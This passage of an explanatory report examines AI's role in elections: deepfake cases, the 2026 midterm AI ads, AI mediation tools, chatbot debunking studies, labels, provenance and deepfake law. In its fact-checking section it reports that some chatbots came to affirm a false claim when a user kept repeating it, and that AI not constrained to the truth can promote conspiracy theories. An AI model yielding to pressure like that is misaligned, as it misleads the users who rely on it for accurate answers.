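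The deepfake recording does not explain why two exit polls wrongly put Progressive Slovakia ahead, though their error made the party's defeat look suspicious. Exit pollsters question people who have just voted, so voters' answers would already have reflected any effect of the recording. In a 2024 review of the case, Lluis de Nadal and Peter Jančárik thought that commentators had paid too much attention to the deepfake and too little to Slovaks' low trust in institutions and to politicians who spread disinformation themselves.

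In January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of Democrats received a phone call in which an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. Days later, the Federal Communications Commission banned AI-generated voices in such calls (Tuquero, 2024, *‘Not the AI election’*).

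Biden won the primary as a write-in candidate with about 64% of the vote. The calls numbered about 25,000 at the highest estimate. Even if every call had kept a Biden voter at home, this would only have reduced his margin of victory. We don't know how many people stayed at home because of the calls.

A court changed the outcome of Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate whom most polls had put in single figures, came first in the first round in November with 23%. The Constitutional Court annulled the vote on 6 December, two days before the run-off, after Romania's intelligence services had described thousands of coordinated TikTok accounts, undeclared payments to influencers, and cyberattacks. The authorities later barred Georgescu from the repeat election, which Nicușor Dan won.

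The court mentioned AI in its ruling, but the campaign that the intelligence services described didn't need deepfakes or language models, since people have automated and rented social media accounts for years. TikTok's system for recommending videos is a form of AI, so if it counts, AI can be said to have helped Georgescu, though nobody has established by how much. He finished about 350,000 votes ahead of the third-place candidate, so the campaign would have had to win him roughly that many votes to put him in the run-off. The court didn't estimate how many votes the campaign won him, because it based its decision on the fairness of the contest.

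### The sceptics' review of 2024

More people could vote in national elections in 2024 than in any earlier year, and many commentators expected a flood of deepfakes. At the end of the year, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 election deepfakes that the magazine *Wired* had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, including Venezuela's AI news presenters. They also estimated that making the deceptive ones without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or editing a photograph, would usually have been inexpensive. They concluded that political misinformation depends mainly on people's demand for it, and that better tools don't create that demand.

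Their comparison works well for a single fake, but less well for an operator who wants thousands of them or an amateur with no money. *Wired*'s list also included only cases that journalists had noticed, so it may have missed recordings that circulated in private chat groups.

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay argued in 2025 that fears about AI and elections went beyond the evidence. They argued that voters already receive more political messages than they can read, so more messages add little. Misleading claims mostly reach people who are inclined to believe them, and campaigns change few votes because most people vote for other reasons, such as party loyalty. The later persuasion experiments weaken the last point somewhat, since chatbots persuaded people more than adverts usually do. The low response to campaign chatbots in 2026 suggests that the point about attention has held up better.

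*A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) covers 231 deepfakes about the American presidential election that appeared on social media between May and December 2024. Of these, 149 appeared on six days in August. The burst started at almost exactly the moment xAI gave Grok a new image generator with few restrictions on pictures of politicians. The researchers suggest that campaign events triggered the burst, and the Democratic convention was about to begin, but the Grok release may explain more of it. The researchers measured likes and shares, not votes, and they describe their results as correlations.

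Campaigns' caution may be another reason why 2024 was quiet. A November 2025 study by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, found that campaigns had been wary of generative AI because they feared a bad reaction from voters and the media. Tuquero (2026), in *AI ads skewed Talarico’s words and positions*, sees signs that this attitude is changing. An analyst quoted in Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) also thought that the norms of 2024 were eroding in both parties. If campaigns did hold back in 2024, that year's elections are weak evidence of what will happen when campaigns use AI more freely.

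### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track American election advertising, published its first count of AI-made ads in May, in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). It updated the count in September, in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) reports a further update in October.

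| Date of count | Ads | Spending | From Republican or conservative sponsors | From Democratic or liberal sponsors | With a notice about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% | 18% | 48% |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% | 11% | 31% |
| Mid-October | 220 | $137 million | 81% | 12% | 27% |

The percentages are shares of the ads, not of the spending. For the 2024 elections, the same researchers had found less than $50,000 in spending on AI-made ads. After the midterms, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a final figure of $187 million in spending and reported that 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

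All these totals are probably too low, because the researchers can miss an unlabelled ad that contains no obvious AI images. Some of the growth also comes from better counting. In May the project's staff had only just begun checking ads themselves, and relied mostly on news reports and the notices in ads. Searching for notices finds only ads that have them, so the fall from 48% to 27% in the share of ads with notices may exaggerate how much less open campaigns became about using AI.

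The party gap is too wide for such problems to explain easily, and it matches a survey in which Republican consultants were more likely than Democratic ones to use AI every day. But the gap doesn't show that Republicans deceived voters more, because the project counts any ad that AI generated or enhanced. Many of these ads were jokes that nobody could mistake for real footage. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes ads that showed Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman and Steve Hilton, who ran for governor of California, as a gladiator. An ad in Maine was closer to a forgery. It showed a Republican candidate for governor holding a pile of cash while Barack Obama patted him on the back.

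AI-made ads were also a small part of the campaign. Spending on all political ads had passed $10 billion by late October, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026). Wesleyan had found $137 million in spending on AI-made ads by then, about 1.4% of the total.

### The deepfakes of James Talarico

The best-known deepfakes of the midterms showed James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released the first in March. According to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026), an AI-generated Talarico stood before a Texas flag, recited a remark about "radicalised white men" and terrorism, and added, "So true." Talarico had written the posts that the deepfake read out.

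In June a conservative group called Citizens for Sanity released six more videos. It spent six figures on the campaign, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* (2026). One video showed Talarico in a dress, singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about "changing the gender of all your offspring." He had said that month that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another showed him rolling out a welcome mat at the border for a group of armed men with tattoos. Talarico had said that the border should have a giant welcome mat "and a lock on the door," but the ad left out the lock.

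Talarico's Republican opponent, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton, then released his own deepfake. It showed Talarico sitting at a desk and rewriting the Book of Genesis so that God was "nonbinary" and not a Christian. A notice that AI had generated some of the video appeared after 20 seconds. Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* reports that the script drew on real remarks but changed some wording and removed some context.

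Viewers could have believed that Talarico had spoken the words, because he had said something similar, though probably few thought he had actually rewritten Genesis. This kind of deception is harder to correct than an invented scandal, because a fact-checker has to explain which part of a sentence is genuine, and in doing so repeats the remarks that Talarico's opponents wanted people to hear.

Facebook had shown Citizens for Sanity's ads about 1.4 million times by 22 June. Texas has more than 18 million registered voters, so even if each showing had reached a different voter, over 90% of voters would not have seen the ads on Facebook. The videos also circulated on X, and the later ones came out closer to the election, so people had less time to forget them before voting.

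The result in Texas can't show whether any of this worked. Talarico could win despite deepfakes that cost him two percentage points, and Paxton could win even if deepfakes did nothing, in a state that hadn't elected a Democrat to the Senate since 1988. Other factors could also have affected the result. Paxton had a long history of legal and ethical trouble, including an indictment for securities fraud, though no court convicted him. Fortune (2026) reported in September that Talarico and his allies had spent nearly $30 million on ads since May, against less than $3 million by groups supporting Paxton. The Wesleyan Media Project (2026) then counted over $112 million of advertising in the race between 8 and 27 September, mostly from outside groups. Citizens for Sanity's six-figure campaign would have been less than 1% of that.

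### Did the ads sway anyone?

Hilton lost, but he would probably have lost with any kind of ad, since California last elected a Republican governor in 2006. Hand-picked defeats like his are weak evidence that AI ads don't sway voters, just as hand-picked wins are weak evidence that they do.

The more serious case against the ads is based on what people say about them. In an October survey by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95% of likely voters called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said. Greenwood (2026) reports in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* that consumers tended to prefer ads made by people. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* uses this kind of evidence to argue that the ads might backfire. Sarah Kreps, who heads Cornell's Tech Policy Institute,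 told Axios that Paxton would probably have done better to present Talarico's real quotations on their own.

These are reasons to doubt that AI gives a campaign a large advantage, but none of them measures the effect on votes. People can disapprove of an ad and still think worse of its target. In the experiments, some people did so after watching deepfakes they knew were fake. An ad's use of AI also seems unlikely to matter more than its content. Political ads generally shift few votes, so the safest guess is that these ads also shifted few.

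### Could the harm be slower?

Many researchers accept that deepfakes have not decided elections but think they damage people's trust in real information. Nate Persily of Stanford told Axios that he worries less about people believing fakes than about the liar's dividend. He also fears that people who see a lot of artificial media will become less able to tell what is true and care less about it. Kreps added that constant vigilance is tiring, so people may start to assume that everything is fake.

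This reply has some support, since general warnings about deepfakes made people doubt genuine videos in experiments. It also fits what citizens need from an election better than counting changed votes does. If Texans spend a week arguing about a sentence Talarico never said, then whoever wins, they have lost time they could have spent discussing what he would do in the Senate.

The argument that AI harms elections slowly and invisibly is too easy to make, because it lets people claim harm even when AI doesn't decide an election. Americans' trust in politicians and institutions was falling long before deepfakes existed, so a further fall after 2026 would not show that AI caused it. People who believe in the slower harm should be able to name a result that would change their minds.

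### Data that would test both claims

Surveys are poorly suited to finding small effects on votes. Suppose an ad changes a candidate's share among those who see it from 50% to 50.5%. For a survey to have a margin of error of half a point, it would need n people in each group, where:

n = 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × (1.96 / 0.005)² ≈ 77,000.

Researchers could use official election results, which are free and cover everyone who votes, to test whether a deepfake ad affects the vote. A platform or streaming service that was already going to carry the ad could withhold it from a random selection of areas. Researchers would then compare results in those areas with results elsewhere, adjusting for how each area had voted before. Nobody would see a fake that they wouldn't otherwise have seen. The test would need many small areas, and the service would have to record how many people in each one saw the ad. Campaigns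 could run the same test, but they have little reason to publish their findings.

The effect on trust would take longer to measure. Researchers could follow the same people through several elections, with their consent, and have a platform hide AI-made political ads from a randomly chosen half. Every few months, all the participants would try to tell genuine recordings from fake ones. If Persily is right, the people who see the ads should gradually reject more genuine recordings without getting better at spotting fakes. If the two groups still judged genuine recordings equally well after three or four elections, it would be hard to blame the ads for a loss of trust.

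## Can AI improve political discussion?

People have used language models to build tools to improve political discussion, for instance by helping a group find common ground or by answering a false belief with evidence. Several have worked well in experiments, but there is little evidence yet of how they perform in real disputes, where someone stands to lose from the outcome.

### The Habermas Machine

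Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator and named it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher who thought that people arguing under fair conditions would move towards agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, report experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in groups of five. The groups discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, at about 15 minutes per question:

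1. Each person privately writes a short opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts 16 statements that might express the group's common view.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. The system counts these predictions as votes and picks a winner. It repeats the process to produce several statements.
4. The participants rank these statements themselves, and each writes a private criticism of the winner.
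5. The system uses the criticisms to produce revised statements. The participants rank these too, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

The simulated vote can favour a compromise. Suppose there are three drafts for five people in the nurse's city: adopt the rent cap, reject it, or adopt it but exempt new buildings. Two people want the full cap and two want no cap, but all four rank the exemption second. Only the fifth person ranks it first. When the system compares the drafts in pairs, the exemption beats each of the others by three votes to two.

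The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups. One member of each group acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The human mediators weren't professionals, so this doesn't show that the machine is better than a skilled mediator. Its clearer advantage is speed, since it writes a statement in seconds and people needed several minutes.

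The discussions also brought people's opinions closer together. Agreement, measured as the percentage of a group on one side of a question minus the percentage on the other, rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to a 70–30 split becoming 74–26. People who only read each other's opinions did not move closer. But opinions also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

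The statements represented minority opinions fairly well. People in the minority made up 29% of participants on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. But participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. After the discussions, support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit did not change. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and the machine doesn't check facts. In the town that relied on a faulty study of air pollution, it could have helped everyone agree on a statement that repeated the study's error.

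### The makers' own doubts

*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses further weaknesses. The model that predicts rankings may be less accurate for people who write non-standard English, which would be like miscounting their votes. People could also exaggerate their opinions to pull the statement towards their side, and have more reason to when the result matters. Because participants never talk to each other, they have little chance to build the trust they may need to carry out what they agreed.

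In principle, a mediator of this kind could read thousands of opinions. But a statement acceptable to 1,000 people might say very little, and it would be hard to check whether it rests on opinions that nobody expressed. Tessler and colleagues suggest dividing the 1,000 into 100 groups of ten, finding common ground in each, and then combining the groups' statements in two more stages. People could then check each stage. However, if one person in every group held the same unusual view and each group's statement left it out, the view of 100 people would be lost in the first stage.

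### Conversations with believers in conspiracy theories

Many psychologists have thought that facts do little to change belief in a conspiracy theory, because the belief meets a need, such as feeling in control. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that believers had rarely heard a good answer to their own evidence. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, explain what convinced them, and rate their belief from 0 to 100. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it in a three-round conversation that took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the AI about something else.

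In the published results, belief in the first experiment fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group. In that experiment, 27% of the treatment group ended up below 50 on the scale, compared with 2% of the control group, so most of the treatment group still believed their theory, but less firmly. In the second experiment, belief fell by 12.3 points more in the treatment group.

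The reduction in conspiracy beliefs had not shrunk two months later, whereas less than half of GPT-4o's effect on political opinions remained after one month. One possible reason is that a conspiracy theory depends on particular factual claims, and someone who has seen what is wrong with them may not believe the theory again, while someone who has changed her mind about a policy will keep hearing arguments for her earlier view.

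These exact figures need some caution because *Science*, which published the study, later issued an expression of concern. According to Phelan, who summarised the journal's notice, the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently, and a coding error had added spliced rows to the public data. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the researchers say their reanalysis upholds the findings. Using corrected data they released in September 2026, the researchers still report a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses.

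Later experiments tested why the conversations work. *Just the facts* varied features of the conversation across eight versions with 1,297 people, and the effect persisted despite most of the changes. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, with no significant difference between the groups. The evidence seems to matter more than who people think is presenting it. A human expert could in principle do as well, but few people could answer every believer's particular evidence from memory.

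### The same method can spread false beliefs

AI chatbots can argue both for and against conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both uses with 3,996 Americans and found that people were not inherently less susceptible to AI that misleads than to AI that informs.

Some of their results were more encouraging. Large belief changes were more common when the AI argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for one, and a later correction could undo the effect of arguing for one. Arguing against a theory also greatly improved the practice social media posts that participants wrote, while arguing for one had little effect on them. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote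 them. But a propagandist can leave out that instruction and choose a model that doesn't refuse.

### AI as a fact-checker

In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) report an experiment, run before the 2024 American election, with 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Talking with an AI that fact-checked the claims reduced participants' confidence in them more than simply being told that the claims were wrong. Whether the AI tailored its arguments to participants' information or to their values made no significant difference. The firmest believers changed most, although they also had the most room to change.

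In that experiment, the researchers had told the AI which side to take. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a rumour is true needs it to get the answer right without being told, and to keep to that answer if she disagrees. Hedrih (2026), in *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them*, describes a test of seven language models in which the user kept repeating the same false statement. The best model affirmed it in 0.08% of its responses and the worst in 12.3%. Some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it, so a user who repeats a false claim often enough can get such a model to agree with her.

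People must also trust an AI fact-checker. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they saw it as politically biased. In *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026), American adults used ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate. Those who already accepted the scientific consensus tended to find its answers more credible, so the people who most need a correction may be the least likely to believe it.

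One way around this may be to have AI draft corrections and people approve them. On X, users can write notes that add context to misleading posts, and X shows a note when users who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Tessler and colleagues mention early evidence that a tool similar to the Habermas Machine can improve these notes. A reader who distrusts the AI might still accept a note that people from her own side approved.

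### Help with disagreeing

AI can also help people phrase a disagreement. In a 2023 experiment, Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired Americans who disagreed about gun control for an online conversation. In some pairs, a language model suggested ways for one person to make a message more polite or show that they had understood their partner. They could accept or ignore the suggestions. The partners of people who received suggestions reported better conversations, and people's views on gun policy did not shift. By contrast, when Møller and colleagues gave discussion groups a chat assistant, readers found the comments less informative. The results may differ because Argyle's tool suggested changes to messages people had already written, whereas the chat assistant could supply what to say.

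In *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) object to chatbots that try to make people's views more moderate. Someone whose answer on immigration moves from 7 to 4 on a scale may have reconsidered, but may also have grown tired or deferred to the chatbot. Their prototype, CONSIDER, instead presents a serious case for the opposing view so that users understand their own values better. They base this approach on Mill, although Mill wanted people to hear the other side from someone who believed it. A chatbot can't fully provide that, but a user can try an argument on it without risking a friendship.

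### Formal decisions and informal discussion

In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that language models should be kept well away from formal democratic decisions. They reviewed projects that used models to summarise people's submissions, combine opinions, predict how individuals would vote, or run discussions.

They argue that some democratic activities are valuable in themselves. If a model could predict the nurse's vote on the rent cap perfectly and voted in her place, the result would be the same, but she would no longer be taking part in governing her city. They also argue that people with conflicting interests and unequal power need fair and transparent procedures to settle their disputes. The losing side can recount paper ballots, but it can't easily check why a model predicted that a resident would prefer one statement to another.

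Lazar and Manuali are more hopeful about AI in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account. A mistake there does less damage, because people can still argue about it before anyone decides. But the boundary between discussion and formal decisions isn't always clear. A public consultation is a discussion, but a summary of it may determine what a council reads before it votes. Lazar and Manuali concede that civil servants' analysis of so much text is probably incomplete and biased, so keeping AI out wouldn't make the summary neutral.

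Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) make a more ambitious case in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*. Citizens' assemblies usually have 50 to 200 members, so nearly everyone misses the benefits of taking part, such as learning about the issue and becoming less hostile to opponents. Language models could prompt people to reflect before they post, summarise thousands of contributions and keep the discussion civil, at little extra cost per person. Enríquez and colleagues also want to keep AI away from formal decisions, and cite Lazar and Manuali in support. The two papers differ mainly about how much AI can safely do before people decide.

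*Habermolt* (2026) points out that even with AI mediation, participants must still spend time reading, writing and coming back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives do this for them. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that this would work. The study covers 1,980 runs with groups of five language models on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed. The models were about as respectful as people and gave reasons about as well, but their initial opinions were only about a third as diverse as those of human participants. Discussion also brought opinions in human groups closer together, while the models' opinions moved slightly further apart.

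Flechtner also measured whether participants who agreed about the reasons came to agree about the policies to a similar degree. On this measure, the models improved only about 30% as much as people did. In a small pilot, Flechtner gave the models different personas based on real assembly members' answers. This made the models more diverse than the human groups, but their results on this measure did not improve.

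These results count against letting models deliberate in people's place, but they are less relevant to the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for people to judge. Flechtner separately objects that people may rank one of the machine's statements highly because its wording is acceptable to everyone, without having worked through each other's reasons. The rise in agreement suggests that more than clever wording was involved, but we can't tell from it whether people reasoned better.

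### Who instructs the mediator?

An AI summary does the job of Meiklejohn's moderator, who decides which contributions are distinct enough for the town to hear. Enríquez and colleagues acknowledge that language models often underrepresent minority views in summaries. Suppose 1,000 residents comment on the rent cap and 20 of them, all wheelchair users, explain that landlords would stop paying to repair lifts. A list of the ten most common concerns could easily omit the lift repairs, even though that concern may be the most useful thing the council could learn.

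The designer of a mediator also has to decide what counts as a good result. Suppose five residents rate two statements out of ten. Four give the first statement 9 and one gives it 1, while all five give the second statement 6. The first wins if the rule is to maximize the average rating (7.4 against 6), but the second wins if the rule is to protect the least satisfied person. Researchers tried both kinds of rule in an earlier version of the Habermas Machine. Both are defensible, but an official who saw the ratings before choosing the rule could use that choice to decide which statement wins.

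*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes researcher Palomo Hernández's argument that such choices, along with the training data, build in a particular view of what discussion is for. It also cites Volpe, who objects that Habermas never wanted people to organise discussion around reaching consensus. Mouffe would add that a statement everyone can accept may hide a real conflict. Tessler and colleagues partly answer this by suggesting that the machine could also write statements of the form "we agree on this but disagree on that", though someone would still have to instruct it to do so.

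### Use outside experiments

The tools with the longest record in real politics are simpler than the Habermas Machine. On Polis, an online platform, people post short statements and vote on each other's, and the software groups participants who vote alike. In early 2025 Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to ask residents what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part and cast more than a million votes on about 4,000 ideas, which a language model helped to sort and summarise. Participants agreed widely on many of the ideas. But they chose to take part, so they may not represent the city. It is also easier to agree that an idea is good than to decide what to cut to pay for it.

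In Taiwan, a project called Recursive Public combined Polis with language models that summarised the arguments. Lazar and Manuali report that the project produced a list of priorities for AI policy and guidelines on one of those priorities. They also describe an AI-moderated chatroom that the news organisation Rappler used with focus groups, where the AI asked questions and then suggested policies for participants to vote on. These projects show that AI can help turn many opinions into a usable list, but not that any government changed its policy as a result.

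Stanford's platform for online deliberation has an automated moderator for small groups. Tessler and colleagues cite a study in which participants rated discussions with this moderator about as highly as those with human moderators, including on whether they had considered opposing arguments. The moderator does less than the Habermas Machine, because it manages the conversation and leaves people to say what they agree on.

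## Which protections work, and what do they cost free speech?

Protections that tell voters who is speaking restrict speech less than bans do, but some achieve less than their supporters hope. In one experiment, telling readers that an AI had written an argument made it no less persuasive. American judges have struck down some of the broadest laws against political deepfakes, partly because they think people should answer false speech rather than ban it. The European Union has instead made labels compulsory.

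### Labels and warnings

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested authorship labels on 1,601 Americans. Each participant read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies that few people have firm views on, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it.

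The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but it made no significant difference to their support. Given the margin of error, the label probably reduced the messages' effect by at most 1.7 points compared with no label. The label also didn't change how accurate people thought the message was or how willing they were to share it.

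Some earlier experiments found that labels had an effect. In one, described in the survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), people judged arguments less persuasive when the label named an AI as the author. But an argument can still change the minds of people who rate it less persuasive.

Gallegos and colleagues used messages full of evidence, which readers can assess without knowing who wrote them. A label should matter much more for the invented tenant's story about losing her flat, but whoever invented her has no reason to add one.

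A warning about a chatbot's political bias had a clearer effect. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT tried to change the minds of 2,144 Americans about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the supposed benefits of rent control. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

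On a scale from 0 to 4, belief fell by 1.20 points without a warning and by 0.86 with the strongest one, a 28% smaller effect. The share of people who completely reversed their view was 34% without a warning and 22% with the strongest one. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more and argued more, so they hadn't stopped paying attention.

In this case the warning made a correction less persuasive. The researchers also told Democrats that ChatGPT leaned Republican and told Republicans that it leaned Democratic, and the warning worked on both groups. A campaign could therefore use a baseless warning to discredit any chatbot that contradicted it. Disclosing who paid for a chatbot's advice would be safer than describing its politics, because somebody can check who paid.

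### Signed recordings

Provenance data is a verifiable record, attached to a file, of where it came from and how it was changed. Suppose a guest films the mayor's dinner with a phone that supports it:

1. The phone computes a short code, called a hash, from the video. Changing even one pixel would produce a different hash.
2. The phone adds details such as the time and the type of device, then signs them and the hash with a secret key.
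3. Anyone can use a matching public key to check the signature, and can recompute the hash to check that nobody has altered the video. A certificate links the public key to the phone's maker.
4. If a journalist later trims the video, the editing program adds a new signed entry to the record.

A valid signature shows who signed the file and that it hasn't changed since. It doesn't show that the scene was real, because a forger could film a screen playing a deepfake with a phone that signs its videos. Signatures are most useful when the signer has a reputation to protect. If a broadcaster signed all its videos, for example, viewers could tell them from forgeries that only carry its logo.

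Missing provenance data proves nothing, because many cameras don't create it and many apps delete it when they compress a video. When deepfakes were easy to make, the nurse thought it 36% likely that the dinner video showed a real event. Suppose that 5% of genuine videos reach viewers with their provenance data intact, and that no fakes have any. If the dinner video has none, her estimate should fall only slightly:

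(0.36 × 0.95) / (0.36 × 0.95 + 0.64 × 1) = 0.35, or 35%.

If 90% of genuine videos kept their data, missing data would lower her estimate to about 5%. Provenance data would then be much more useful, but people would also be quick to dismiss a genuine video from a bystander with an old phone, or from a witness who had deleted the data so that the police couldn't trace the phone.

### Proving that a speaker is a person

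Provenance data can't show whether 300 comments about the rent cap came from 300 people. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a form of proof of personhood, a way to show that an account belongs to a real person without revealing which one. An issuer must give each person at most one credential, and people must be able to use it under a different pseudonym on every service, so that nobody can link their activities across services, even if the issuer and the services share their records.

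A state might issue a credential to everyone who has a tax number, perhaps after meeting them in person. The nurse would keep hers on her phone. When she comments on the city's website, the phone sends a mathematical proof that she holds a valid credential, without revealing which one. The phone also computes a pseudonym from her secret key and the website's name. She always gets the same pseudonym on that website, so she can't register twice, but she gets an unrelated one on the tenants' forum.

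The opponent who submitted 300 comments under invented names would need 300 credentials. He could still buy or borrow some, and might get one from each of several issuers. He could also have a chatbot write everything he posts, since the credential shows only that a person holds the account. Adler and colleagues assume that AI can't break the best cryptography, so issuers would have to replace any method that AI learned to break.

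Such credentials threaten anonymous speech less than a rule requiring real names would. The engineer who knows that the river runs too low could post about it without her employer finding out. But she can't inspect the system, and if she didn't trust it, she would probably say nothing. If the government were the only issuer, it could also refuse a critic a credential, shutting her out of every service that required one. Adler and colleagues recognise these dangers and favour having several issuers.

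American law strongly protects anonymous political speech. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on unsigned campaign leaflets. A city that wants proof that commenters are real residents could avoid most of the conflict with this protection by reading every comment but counting only those with a credential. An engineer could then warn the council without a credential, and comments from invented residents wouldn't affect the count.

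### Why American courts protect political lies

Under the counter-speech doctrine, the usual remedy for harmful speech is more speech. Justice Brandeis gave the doctrine its classic statement in *Whitney v. California* (1927), where he wrote that if there is time to expose a falsehood through discussion, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence."

The leading modern case involved Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board who falsely claimed to have won the Medal of Honor. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law that made this a crime. Four justices concluded that the First Amendment protects some false statements, and wrote that "the remedy for speech that is false is speech that is true." Two others agreed with the result on narrower grounds. The government can still punish some lies that cause specific harm, such as fraud and defamation.

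The main reason for protecting lies is distrust of whoever would punish them. Dawood (2025), in *First Amendment Governance*, quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning that officials who are allowed to punish falsehoods "will end up punishing dissent." Courts therefore apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict political speech because of its content. Under this test, the government must show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would protect that interest. Counter-speech is less restrictive than a ban, so the government has to show that counter-speech wouldn't work.

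Lies about when or how to vote are the easiest to ban. An official can check the date of an election without judging anybody's politics, and there may be no time to correct a lie before people vote. According to Dawood, the Supreme Court indicated in a 2018 case brought by the Minnesota Voters Alliance that states may ban such lies. But Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026) reports that in August, before the midterms, a federal appeals court exempted the same group from Minnesota's law on election misinformation.

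### State laws against deepfakes

No federal law regulates deepfakes in political ads, but by June 2026 more than 30 states had passed laws that do, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wiley. Most require a disclaimer. Some, including Maryland and Texas, ban realistic fakes meant to deceive voters. Others, such as Virginia, let people sue anyone who uses AI to depict them without permission.

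Many of these laws apply only near an election. Minnesota's covers the last 90 days and Montana's the last 60. A shorter window restricts less speech but also covers fewer fakes. Texas's ban covers only the last 30 days, so it didn't apply to the deepfakes of James Talarico that appeared in March and June.

Oregon's disclaimer law had its first test in 2026. *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (VanderHart, 2026) describes the state's investigation of Jonathan Lockwood, who had run for Congress, over unlabelled AI videos he posted during the Republican primary. One showed the state's governor and a congresswoman, with glowing eyes and claws, tormenting children in a Satanic ritual. The law covers fabricated depictions of real people's actions that a reasonable person would believe are real, and it exempts satire. Lockwood denies breaking the law, and it is hard to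 imagine anyone mistaking the ritual for real footage. He could be fined up to $10,000 if a judge found that he broke it.

A candidate in another race had complained about the videos on 15 May. Officials were still investigating in July, long after Lockwood had lost the primary. By then, the video with the ritual had more than 300,000 views on Facebook.

California's law was broader. In July 2024 Christopher Kohls posted a parody advert in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it, and in September he signed AB 2839, a law against deceptive election content. The law let anyone who received such content sue, and it required satirists to add a prominent disclaimer. Kohls challenged it in court the day Newsom signed it.

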